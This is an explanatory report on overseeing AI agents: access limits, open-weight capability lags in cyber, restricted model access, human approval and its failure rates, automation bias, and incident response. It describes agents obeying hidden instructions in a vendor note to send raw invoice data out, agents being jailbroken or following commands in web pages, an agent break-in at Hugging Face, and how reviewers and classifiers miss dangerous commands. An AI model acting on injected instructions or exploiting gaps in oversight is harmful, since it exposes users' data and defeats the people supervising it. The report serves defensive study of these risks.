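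The mistake is the same in all four cases. If the agent does 50 such jobs a day and makes this mistake once in 10,000 jobs, the shop can expect it about every 200 days. A guardrail that made the mistake ten times rarer would extend that to about five and a half years, but if the agent had rights over the backups, a single mistake could still ruin the business. Confining the agent to a test copy leaves the mistake just as frequent but reduces the time lost to 20 minutes.

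Access limits support resilience as well as prevention, because they cap the damage an agent can do and protect the backups the shop needs to recover. They also work regardless of why the agent misbehaved. If a read-only agent tries to delete data, the database rejects the request whether the agent misread its instructions, was jailbroken by a user or followed commands hidden in a web page.

Access can be restricted only as far as the job allows. An agent with read-only access to customer records can still leak every address if it can also send email. An agent that pays a shop's suppliers has to be able to move money, although the shop can restrict it to known suppliers and a daily maximum. Access rights also tend to accumulate, because an engineer who grants administrator rights to fix an urgent problem may forget to remove them. Isolation can fail too, as it did in some tests of AI agents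 in 2026.

### The adaptation buffer

Limits on users mainly delay misuse, and do little to cap the damage once the wrong person has a model. Helen Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* explains why the delay is temporary. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once some model has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. According to Toner, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often be done on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A government can follow the frontier by watching a few huge data centres, but to keep terrorists from ever getting a model that could help them attack the power grid, it has to watch more and more people and machines as the computing requirement shrinks.

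Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an adaptation buffer. It is a limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. They could help operators of critical infrastructure rework their security, build the newest models' abilities into defensive software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. Against biological threats, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and expand disease monitoring. (Toner offers these as sketches and says that she is not an expert in either field.)

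The length of the buffer is roughly:

date the capability becomes widely available − date people can clearly foresee it

There are therefore two ways to lengthen the buffer. A developer can delay the spread of a capability, for example by keeping a new model private for some months, or researchers can forecast the capability earlier. Toner supports both, although she opposes nonproliferation as an indefinite policy. She thought that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because companies' own tests had given clear enough warning.

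She doesn't claim that the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats could arrive at once, or someone could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also doesn't extend the argument to AI systems that escape human control, where she is much less confident that people could adapt in time.

### How long the buffer lasts

The lag between closed and open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how long access restrictions can limit who has a capability, because nobody can restrict an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its general index of capabilities. In October 2025, the average lag was about three months, according to Epoch AI's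 *Open-weight models*.

For computer attacks the lag appears to be somewhat longer. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months, down from six to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on short cyber tasks as closed models released four months before it. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it uses fewer tests. Lyptus Research estimated the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder, and in October Epoch AI put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

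Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model with unusually strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. If defenders started work that day, a buffer of four to seven months would have run out between early August and early November. But AISI warned against this kind of projection because Mythos Preview was one of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen, and past lags don't show how soon open-weight models will match it.

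Later evidence is mixed on how much time access restrictions provide. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 was still significantly below the newest frontier models in July. In a simulated network attack, TechInformed reports, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports that in June Anthropic expected abilities like those of Mythos to become more common within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. The blogger jyn thinks that time has already run out, because almost anyone with some savings can now run GLM-5.3 Flash day and night to attack other people's systems.

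An attacker may not have to wait for a better model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a weaker model can sometimes catch up by doing more computing on each task. DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model, beat the generally superior Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Lyptus found that with five times the token budget, GPT-5.3 Codex went from handling hacking tasks that take a person 3.1 hours to handling ones that take 10.5 hours. The lag between release dates may therefore overstate how much time defenders have against a well-funded attacker.

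### Who got access in 2026

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, including large technology companies such as Amazon Web Services, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. It committed $100 million in usage credits to this programme, called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), access was restricted because no company, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

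In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in at least 15 countries, in sectors such as energy, water and healthcare. Techzine, citing the Financial Times, reports that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access. In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for security professionals. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes the combined programme's three tiers and how Claude Opus 5.5 performed with each tier's safeguards on a benchmark of multistage cyber operations. Anthropic ran each of the benchmark's 10 challenges five times.

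| Access | Who can get it | What it permits | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Any customer | Reviewing code, finding flaws in one's own source code | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Internal and government red teams, security testing firms | Authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | 34 of 50 |
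| Specialized | A small group authorised to test power grids, flight systems and the like | The fewest restrictions | No figure given |

The step from Defense to Red Team access makes by far the largest difference. At that step, individual researchers are also no longer eligible, and reviews take a few weeks instead of a few days. Anthropic and the US government jointly review each applicant for the Specialized tier.

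OpenAI also requires organisations to register before they can use its models that are best at exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and said only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 for a much shorter time, giving vetted security partners two weeks to evaluate the model before it published the weights.

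The US government imposed its own restriction on Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, and later lifted it. IBM's *Can AI guardrails stop cyber threats?* attributes the restriction to potential security risks that unspecified national security officials raised. Unless officials explain what they feared and what changed, outsiders can't judge whether the restriction gained useful time.

### What defenders did with the time

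Mozilla had the most impressive results, fixing 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 over the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Access to Mythos Preview explains only part of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits better techniques for directing the models and filtering out their false alarms.

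Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure covers only 33 organisations, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*, and Anthropic thinks the true number may be at least five times higher. Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software. By October there were more than 9,300 patches. One patch can fix several flaws, but defenders were still finding flaws much faster than they were repairing them.

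The gap between finding flaws and fixing them is widest in open-source software, where volunteers do much of the repair work. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By the end of November, maintainers had patched 629 of 5,087 flaws, or about one in eight, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

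VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a bleaker count of 217 fixes for 37,966 findings. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, took these numbers from Anthropic's public ledger, which appears incomplete. In September, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found 202 fixes in the ledger when Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Many of the findings were also still awaiting human review. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objects that Anthropic withholds the details outsiders need to test its claims.

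Some of the unrepaired flaws matter less than Anthropic's early figures suggested. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high in severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. VulnCheck also traced 442 flaws in the public catalogue to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The repairs may have come in time, or attackers may have had easier ways in.

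Even a prompt repair uses up much of the buffer. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch. If a maintainer delivers a patch on day 89, users have until about day 134 to install it before the full details come out. The whole process then takes almost four and a half months, which is longer than Epoch's general lag.

Attackers may not wait for a flaw's details to be published, because the fix itself shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3, a downloadable model, had turned the fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release. For flaws of this kind, users are exposed from the time the fix is published until it reaches them.

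From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws after 30 days instead of 90 because another model is increasingly likely to find the same flaw, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). It expects to allow more time for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards, where repairs are slow.

Four to seven months is therefore enough for a well-staffed company to find and fix hundreds of flaws in software it owns and can update itself. It is not enough for volunteers to clear a backlog of thousands, or for a power company to replace equipment it can rarely switch off. An organisation that got Mythos Preview in June had only two to five months on the same estimate, because about two had already passed.

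### Unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

A small group reportedly gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group communicated through a private Discord channel and reached the model through a contractor's systems by guessing the model's web address. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor and the guess drew on information about Anthropic's practices from an earlier leak. The group reportedly used the model continuously, but not for cyberattacks. Without fully confirming the group's account, Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems.

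If the account is right, vetting partner organisations did not address the weakness, which was how much a contractor's login could access. Limiting who can use a system works only if what each login can access is also limited. In the October programme, Anthropic requires phishing-resistant logins and controlled credentials for Red Team access, a sensible response to this kind of risk.

Wider access makes leaks more likely. If each organisation gives 20 people access to the model, and each person has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 10% with 50 organisations and about 33% with 200. Such a leak is less serious than the theft of the model's weights, because the developer can close the account once it notices.

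### What restrictions cost

Bernardi and colleagues point out that restrictions also keep models from people who would use them well. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

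Papadatos has the stronger argument in the case of hospitals, but that doesn't mean defenders should go without the capability, because vetted access can give it to them while keeping it from most attackers. A review that takes a few days is no help to a company already under attack, so defenders need to apply before an emergency. Those who don't qualify can still do a lot with publicly available models. Anthropic's business customers, for example, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks after the company released a security tool for them.

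Restriction also gives a few companies, and sometimes one government, the power to decide who gets the best defences. HaystackID writes that defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool". A small water company may face the same attackers as a Glasswing member, and a start-up may have to compete with a member. Outsiders do get some benefit, because when a partner repairs widely used software, everyone who installs the update is safer. Anthropic also widened the programme within two months, and in August it added a $35 million fund of usage credits for open-source developers and critical infrastructure. But this doesn't help an outsider whose custom-built software has many vulnerabilities, and applicants still depend on Anthropic's judgement. Published criteria and a right of appeal would address some of the objection.

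Toner's worry about concentrated power applies mainly to permanent restrictions, because a government would need increasingly intrusive surveillance to enforce them. A developer can withhold a model for six months without any such surveillance.

Restrictions can also backfire inside an organisation when staff work around them. An analyst who can't use the approved model for a malware investigation may paste the company's files into a personal account on another service, or download an open-weight model that nobody in the company monitors. An engineer who waits two days for every permission may start sharing an administrator's password, which defeats least privilege. Managers can reduce the temptation by making the approved route quicker than the workaround. For example, they can grant routine rights automatically for an hour and keep slow reviews for live data and backups. Anthropic similarly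 gives qualifying organisations Defense access while they wait for the Red Team tier.

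## What human approval can and cannot catch

An agent with limited access can still take the actions its job requires, such as moving money. Many organisations therefore also have a person oversee it. That person can approve each action beforehand, watch the agent work and interrupt it, or review its work afterwards.

Suppose an online shop's agent is about to email 5,000 customers a price list with a mistake in it. If an employee has to approve the mailing and spots the mistake, no customer gets the wrong prices. If the employee watches the mailing go out and stops it after 300 messages, the shop has to write to those 300 customers again. If the employee only checks the log the next morning, the shop has to correct or honour the wrong prices for all 5,000.

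Approval beforehand is purely preventive. Interrupting the mailing also prevents 4,700 wrong messages, but for the 300 already sent it begins the response. The next morning's review is mostly response, although it can prevent the agent from repeating the mistake. Interruption and review are of little use unless the shop can stop the agent and undo or correct what it did.

People who work with agents tend to mix these forms. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight happened before the agent started. The developers set limits in advance and planned the task with the agent, then monitored it and reviewed the result. Some products also let the reviewer do more than approve or reject an action. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*,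 Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who changes the details of an action or adds missing context before it goes ahead.

### What a reviewer needs

Approval works only if the reviewer understands the action, has time to think about it, can refuse without penalty, and receives few enough requests to pay attention to each. *From model failure to system harm*, an article on AI in healthcare, lists similar conditions for clinicians: knowledge, mental space, authority to decide, and a real opportunity to intervene.

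A developer who refuses approval rarely faces a formal penalty, but may have to explain the decision, find another way to do the job and tell a colleague that the release will be late. Even small inconveniences seem to matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra effort.

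A high volume of requests can lead reviewers to rush. If an agent sends 400 requests a day and the reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the review takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees one about every two and a half days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. A reviewer who spends only three seconds on each request finishes in 20 minutes, and because nothing bad happens on most days, the shortcut looks sensible.

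This habit of approving without paying attention is called approval fatigue, and attackers could exploit it. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

People can and do approve long series of agent actions one by one, though they may miss a harmful one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) overstates the difficulty when it calls approval of each action in a long agent task "impossible by construction".

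Reviewers may also get worse at the work they are reviewing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who delegate a task for long enough lose the skill they need to judge it. A developer who stops writing code, for example, gets less practice at spotting a bad line. Automation researchers have long studied this problem, but the evidence on AI agents is still early. Mitchell and her co-authors suggest rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue and giving them regular practice at the underlying work.

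### Requests that hide their consequences

Even a fresh and attentive reviewer can approve a harmful action if the request doesn't show what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent obeys hidden instructions in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To see that the file contains raw invoice rows, the user would have to check what the agent did several steps earlier.

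The researchers tested four ways of presenting such requests on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
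| Those details, the user's original instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Arranging it better may have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the difference between the last two displays was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The analysis was exploratory and was not registered in advance.

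Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, under fairly favourable conditions. They each made only 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe, so they had good reason to stay suspicious. Someone who has just approved 1,000 harmless requests will probably do worse. The better displays also took longer to review and led to more wrongful refusals. At 33 seconds each, 400 requests would take about 3 hours and 40 minutes.

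This kind of display also depends on software that traces where each file came from. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and the reviewer would get no warning about the rest.

### How people approve an agent's commands

Some of the best data on real approvals comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the agent by default asked for approval before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether an action may go ahead. In August it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans.

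Anthropic's case for auto mode rests partly on how seldom users refuse permission requests. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. Anthropic suggests that many users approve by reflex. The approval rate alone can't establish that, because if 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

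The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests that they read them. Plans are easier to read than shell commands and come up much less often. The figure doesn't measure how many dangers users catch, since they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another method.

Many users had also switched off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks bypassed altogether.

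Some of these users may have replaced approval with live supervision. According to The Decoder, new users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users grant more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%. The Singapore Consensus takes this as a sign that oversight changes form rather than disappearing. That is plausible, but a count of interruptions doesn't show whether users stopped the agent when it was about to do damage or when it was taking too long.

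To measure whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, although nothing dangerous would run if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused a dangerous command. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and testers caught only 6 of the 116 it let through.

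If those rates held for the reviewer with 400 requests a day, a harmful command would get through about once every 2.9 days. Without a reviewer, one would get through every 2.5 days.

Real developers might do better, because the testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a deleted database would not have been their own. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers get more out of an agent that runs for hours without stopping. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is what one would expect from approval fatigue, and developers see far more than 50 prompts in a working day.

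Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a model, rather than a person, graded the harm.

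A classifier that replaces the human reviewer is another guardrail with gaps. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode, which uses such a classifier, missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, one user had asked Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes but had not given it permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

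### Deference to automated advice

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and discount evidence against it, can affect even a reviewer who is neither tired nor overloaded. Most experiments on it come from medicine, where researchers know the correct diagnosis and can show doctors a wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgement by 26%.

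*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect in a study of 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The most experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

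Someone who agrees with an AI system's wrong suggestion might have made the same error without it, because some cases mislead both people and software. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised simulation in which doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI system in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Doctors in a comparison group, who never saw the AI's suggestion, made the same mistake as the system in 19 of 47 consultations (40%). The difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

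The results also vary with who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found none all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Several of the other nine used online workers, who had no stake in the answer and a reason to finish quickly. Anthropic's paid testers had similar incentives, but the radiologists did not.

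Reviewers of AI agents often have to judge finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The researchers had told participants that passing these checks did not guarantee correct code.

Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five, so an operator could not have found the bad reviews by asking reviewers how sure they were. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. That doesn't prove more time would have helped, because finding and repairing a defect also takes time.

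A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came right after one in which the automatic checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. These numbers are small. If the pattern is real, people reviewing an agent that usually works well get few reminders to be careful.

Changing when people see an AI system's advice does not easily improve their decisions. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested ways of withholding the system's answer until people had time to think for themselves. This could reduce their reliance on wrong advice, but it also made them reject or miss more correct advice, and overall performance stayed about the same.

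### Green's objection to oversight policies

Before AI agents were common, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also do harm by creating a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm on the grounds that an official will check it, and then blame the official when something goes wrong.

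Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically before the agency could use the algorithm.

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux accepts that human overseers are often unreliable and may lack competence or have harmful incentives. He would keep them but design their institutions on the assumption that they may fail, for example by requiring them to justify their decisions and limiting how long they serve. Mitchell and her co-authors also want to keep and improve human oversight, and put more of the burden on the companies that build and deploy agents.

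There is also some evidence that people improve agents' work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites three systems in which agents performed better with a person involved than on their own. But that research is about completing tasks, where the person can supply missing knowledge or preferences, and it provides little evidence about whether the person would notice a rare and dangerous action.

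Green's demand for evidence is the most useful part of his argument for organisations that run agents, even if they don't share his pessimism. An operator can test reviewers roughly as Anthropic did, by occasionally showing them an imitation of a dangerous request, making sure that approving it has no effect, and counting how many refuse. If reviewers catch 5%, the operator knows not to rely on them. Telling reviewers their results may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first solutions had done, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice could explain part of the increase.

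### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and her co-authors, the overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, stay alert to automation bias, disregard, override or reverse what the system does, and intervene while it runs.

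This duty is broader than asking someone to approve each action, and an approval button may not satisfy it. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, points out that a record of an approval doesn't show what the oversight involved. If a clinician overrides an AI recommendation, the hospital may need to show months later what the clinician saw and which version of the model produced the advice.

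The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias. But Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it divides responsibility for reducing the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Providers must enable overseers to be aware of the bias. But a provider's warning has limited effect, because the deployer decides how many cases each person reviews and what happens to an employee who often refuses approval.

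The Article 14 duty does not apply yet, because the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. A coding agent that a developer uses for ordinary software will usually fall outside Article 14, so its operator has to decide how much approval to require.

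### When approval is worth its cost

Approving a request is worth the reviewer's time if:

h × c × L > k

Here h is the chance that the request is harmful, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful one, L is the loss that refusing it avoids, and k is the loss that the review itself causes through wages, delays and wrongful refusals. L is small if the organisation can easily undo the action, such as deleting a file that a backup can restore in two minutes. It is larger for an action that nobody can undo, such as leaking a customer list.

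A payment to a new supplier suits approval well. Suppose a firm makes three such payments a week, each of about $20,000, and 1 in 500 is fraudulent or mistaken. An employee spends 10 minutes comparing the name, amount and bank account with the contract, and phones the supplier on a number from an independent source. At $60 an hour the check costs $10. If it catches 80% of bad payments, it avoids an average loss of $32 per payment, so it is worth doing. (The figures are invented, but a firm could put in its own.)

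The employee can understand the request and check it against something other than the agent's own description. Three requests a week leave plenty of time to do this. The phone call is essential because, if the agent took the bank details from a forged invoice, its summary of the payment will be consistent but wrong.

A long chain of shell commands is much less suited to human approval. An agent may write a script called cleanup.py, an hour later change a setting that the script uses, and then ask to run it. The reviewer sees only a request to run cleanup.py and can't tell from it what the script will delete. To find out, the reviewer would have to read the script and trace the setting, with 399 other requests to review that day.

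At 30 seconds each, these reviews cost about 50 cents, or $200 a day. If 1 command in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer catches 13.6% of those, as Anthropic's testers did, approval pays for itself only when the average harmful command would do more than about $3,700 in damage. The loss will usually be far smaller if the agent is working on a test copy. If the agent can reach live customer data, the loss may be far greater, so even poor review could pay for itself. The reviewer would still miss most of the harmful commands.

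The operator can make approval more effective by asking for it less often and at better moments. Users can be asked to approve the plan for the whole task, which they do seem to read, or to check the work at selected points. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a model for placing these checks, based on the time each check takes and the time lost if an error spreads. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred this to checking only at the end, and they finished tasks 13.54% faster. The study counted only time, so an operator worried about irreversible damage would have to add checks before the steps that could cause it.

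*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding explicitly how much oversight to require for each type of risky action, including financial transfers, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes approval gates for sensitive or irreversible actions.

Suppose the operator writes rules that send only 5 of the 400 daily commands to a person, and that these 5 include 80% of the harmful ones. About 1 in 16 of the requests the reviewer sees is then harmful, instead of 1 in 1,000. The reviewer can spend five minutes on each, enough to open the script, and the day's reviews cost $25 instead of $200. If the reviewer catches 80% of the harmful requests they see, the rules and review together stop 64% of all harmful commands, compared with 13.6% when a tired reviewer sees everything.

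The result depends on the rules selecting the right five. Under these assumptions, about one harmful command a week would still run, and in more than half of those cases no one would have seen it first.

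## How an organisation detects, contains and recovers from an AI failure

When a harmful action gets past the guardrails, the access limits and the reviewer, whoever is on duty has to respond. The damage depends largely on how long the action continues.

Suppose an online shop's customer-service agent can look up orders, answer questions and pay refunds of up to $200. It usually pays about 30 refunds an hour. At 6 p.m. on a Friday it starts paying about 20 extra ones an hour, averaging $60 each, to customers who haven't sent anything back. No error message appears, because each of these refunds is a valid payment within the agent's rights. The shop is losing $1,200 an hour. (The shop and its figures are invented.)

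### How three times limit the loss

Time to detect runs from the first wrong refund until a person notices the problem or an automatic check flags it. Time to contain runs from then until the wrong refunds stop, and time to recover runs from when they stop until normal service is back. Not all organisations start measuring these times at the same points, so two firms' figures may not be comparable.

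With D, C and R for the times to detect, contain and recover, the loss has an upper limit:

loss ≤ r × (D + C) + w × R + f

Here r is the most the failure can cost per hour, w is the hourly cost of working without the agent, and f covers one-off repairs such as writing to customers. If two extra people at $20 an hour handle refunds while the agent is out of action, w is $40. Leaving f aside, the shop's weekend could go in two ways:

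| | The bookkeeper notices on Monday at 9 a.m. | An alarm goes off on Friday at 8 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 63 hours | 2 hours |
| Time to contain | 2 hours, mostly spent finding out who may stop the agent | 15 minutes |
| Wrong refunds | 1,300, worth $78,000 | 45, worth $2,700 |
| Time to recover | 72 hours, costing $2,880 | 72 hours, costing $2,880 |
| Total | $80,880 | $5,580 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from noticing sooner. The faster containment saves only $2,100.

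In faster systems, the minutes after detection matter much more. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal for how AI developers should respond to incidents, gives the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of faulty software. At more than $7 million a minute, even looking up a manager's phone number would take too long.

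The formula gives a limit only if something enforces r. The shop's payment system could cap refunds at $4,000 an hour, whatever the agent requests. Even then, an unattended weekend of 63 hours could cost $252,000, so the cap is not much use unless somebody is also watching.

### What the shop decides beforehand

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), also known as SP 800-61 revision 3, is the current incident response guide from NIST, the US standards agency. It is based on the premise that another incident is inevitable. The 2012 edition treated response as the occasional work of a separate team, which usually finished within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, and involves lawyers, press officers, system owners and outside suppliers.

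The guide divides this work into six functions. Govern, identify and protect are mostly done in advance, while detect, respond and recover make up the response. O'Brien and colleagues divide much the same work into four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up.

Both stress the need to settle who has the authority to act. Nelson and colleagues say an organisation's policy should name the roles that can disconnect or shut down technology, and note that senior leaders may reserve decisions about critical services for themselves. O'Brien and colleagues describe a system that gives this authority to more people, the Andon cord, which lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop the line. Amazon adopted the idea for customer service, where support staff can pull a product from sale after reports of defects.

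The shop can decide who may stop the agent based on what a mistaken stop would cost. If pausing refunds for an hour costs $50 in extra work and annoyed customers, and an hour's delay in stopping a real failure costs $1,200, a pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real failure is above about 4%. The support lead on duty should therefore be able to pause refunds without asking anyone. Switching off the whole agent, which also answers hundreds of questions an hour, might need approval from the duty manager, or from a named deputy if the manager doesn't answer the phone.

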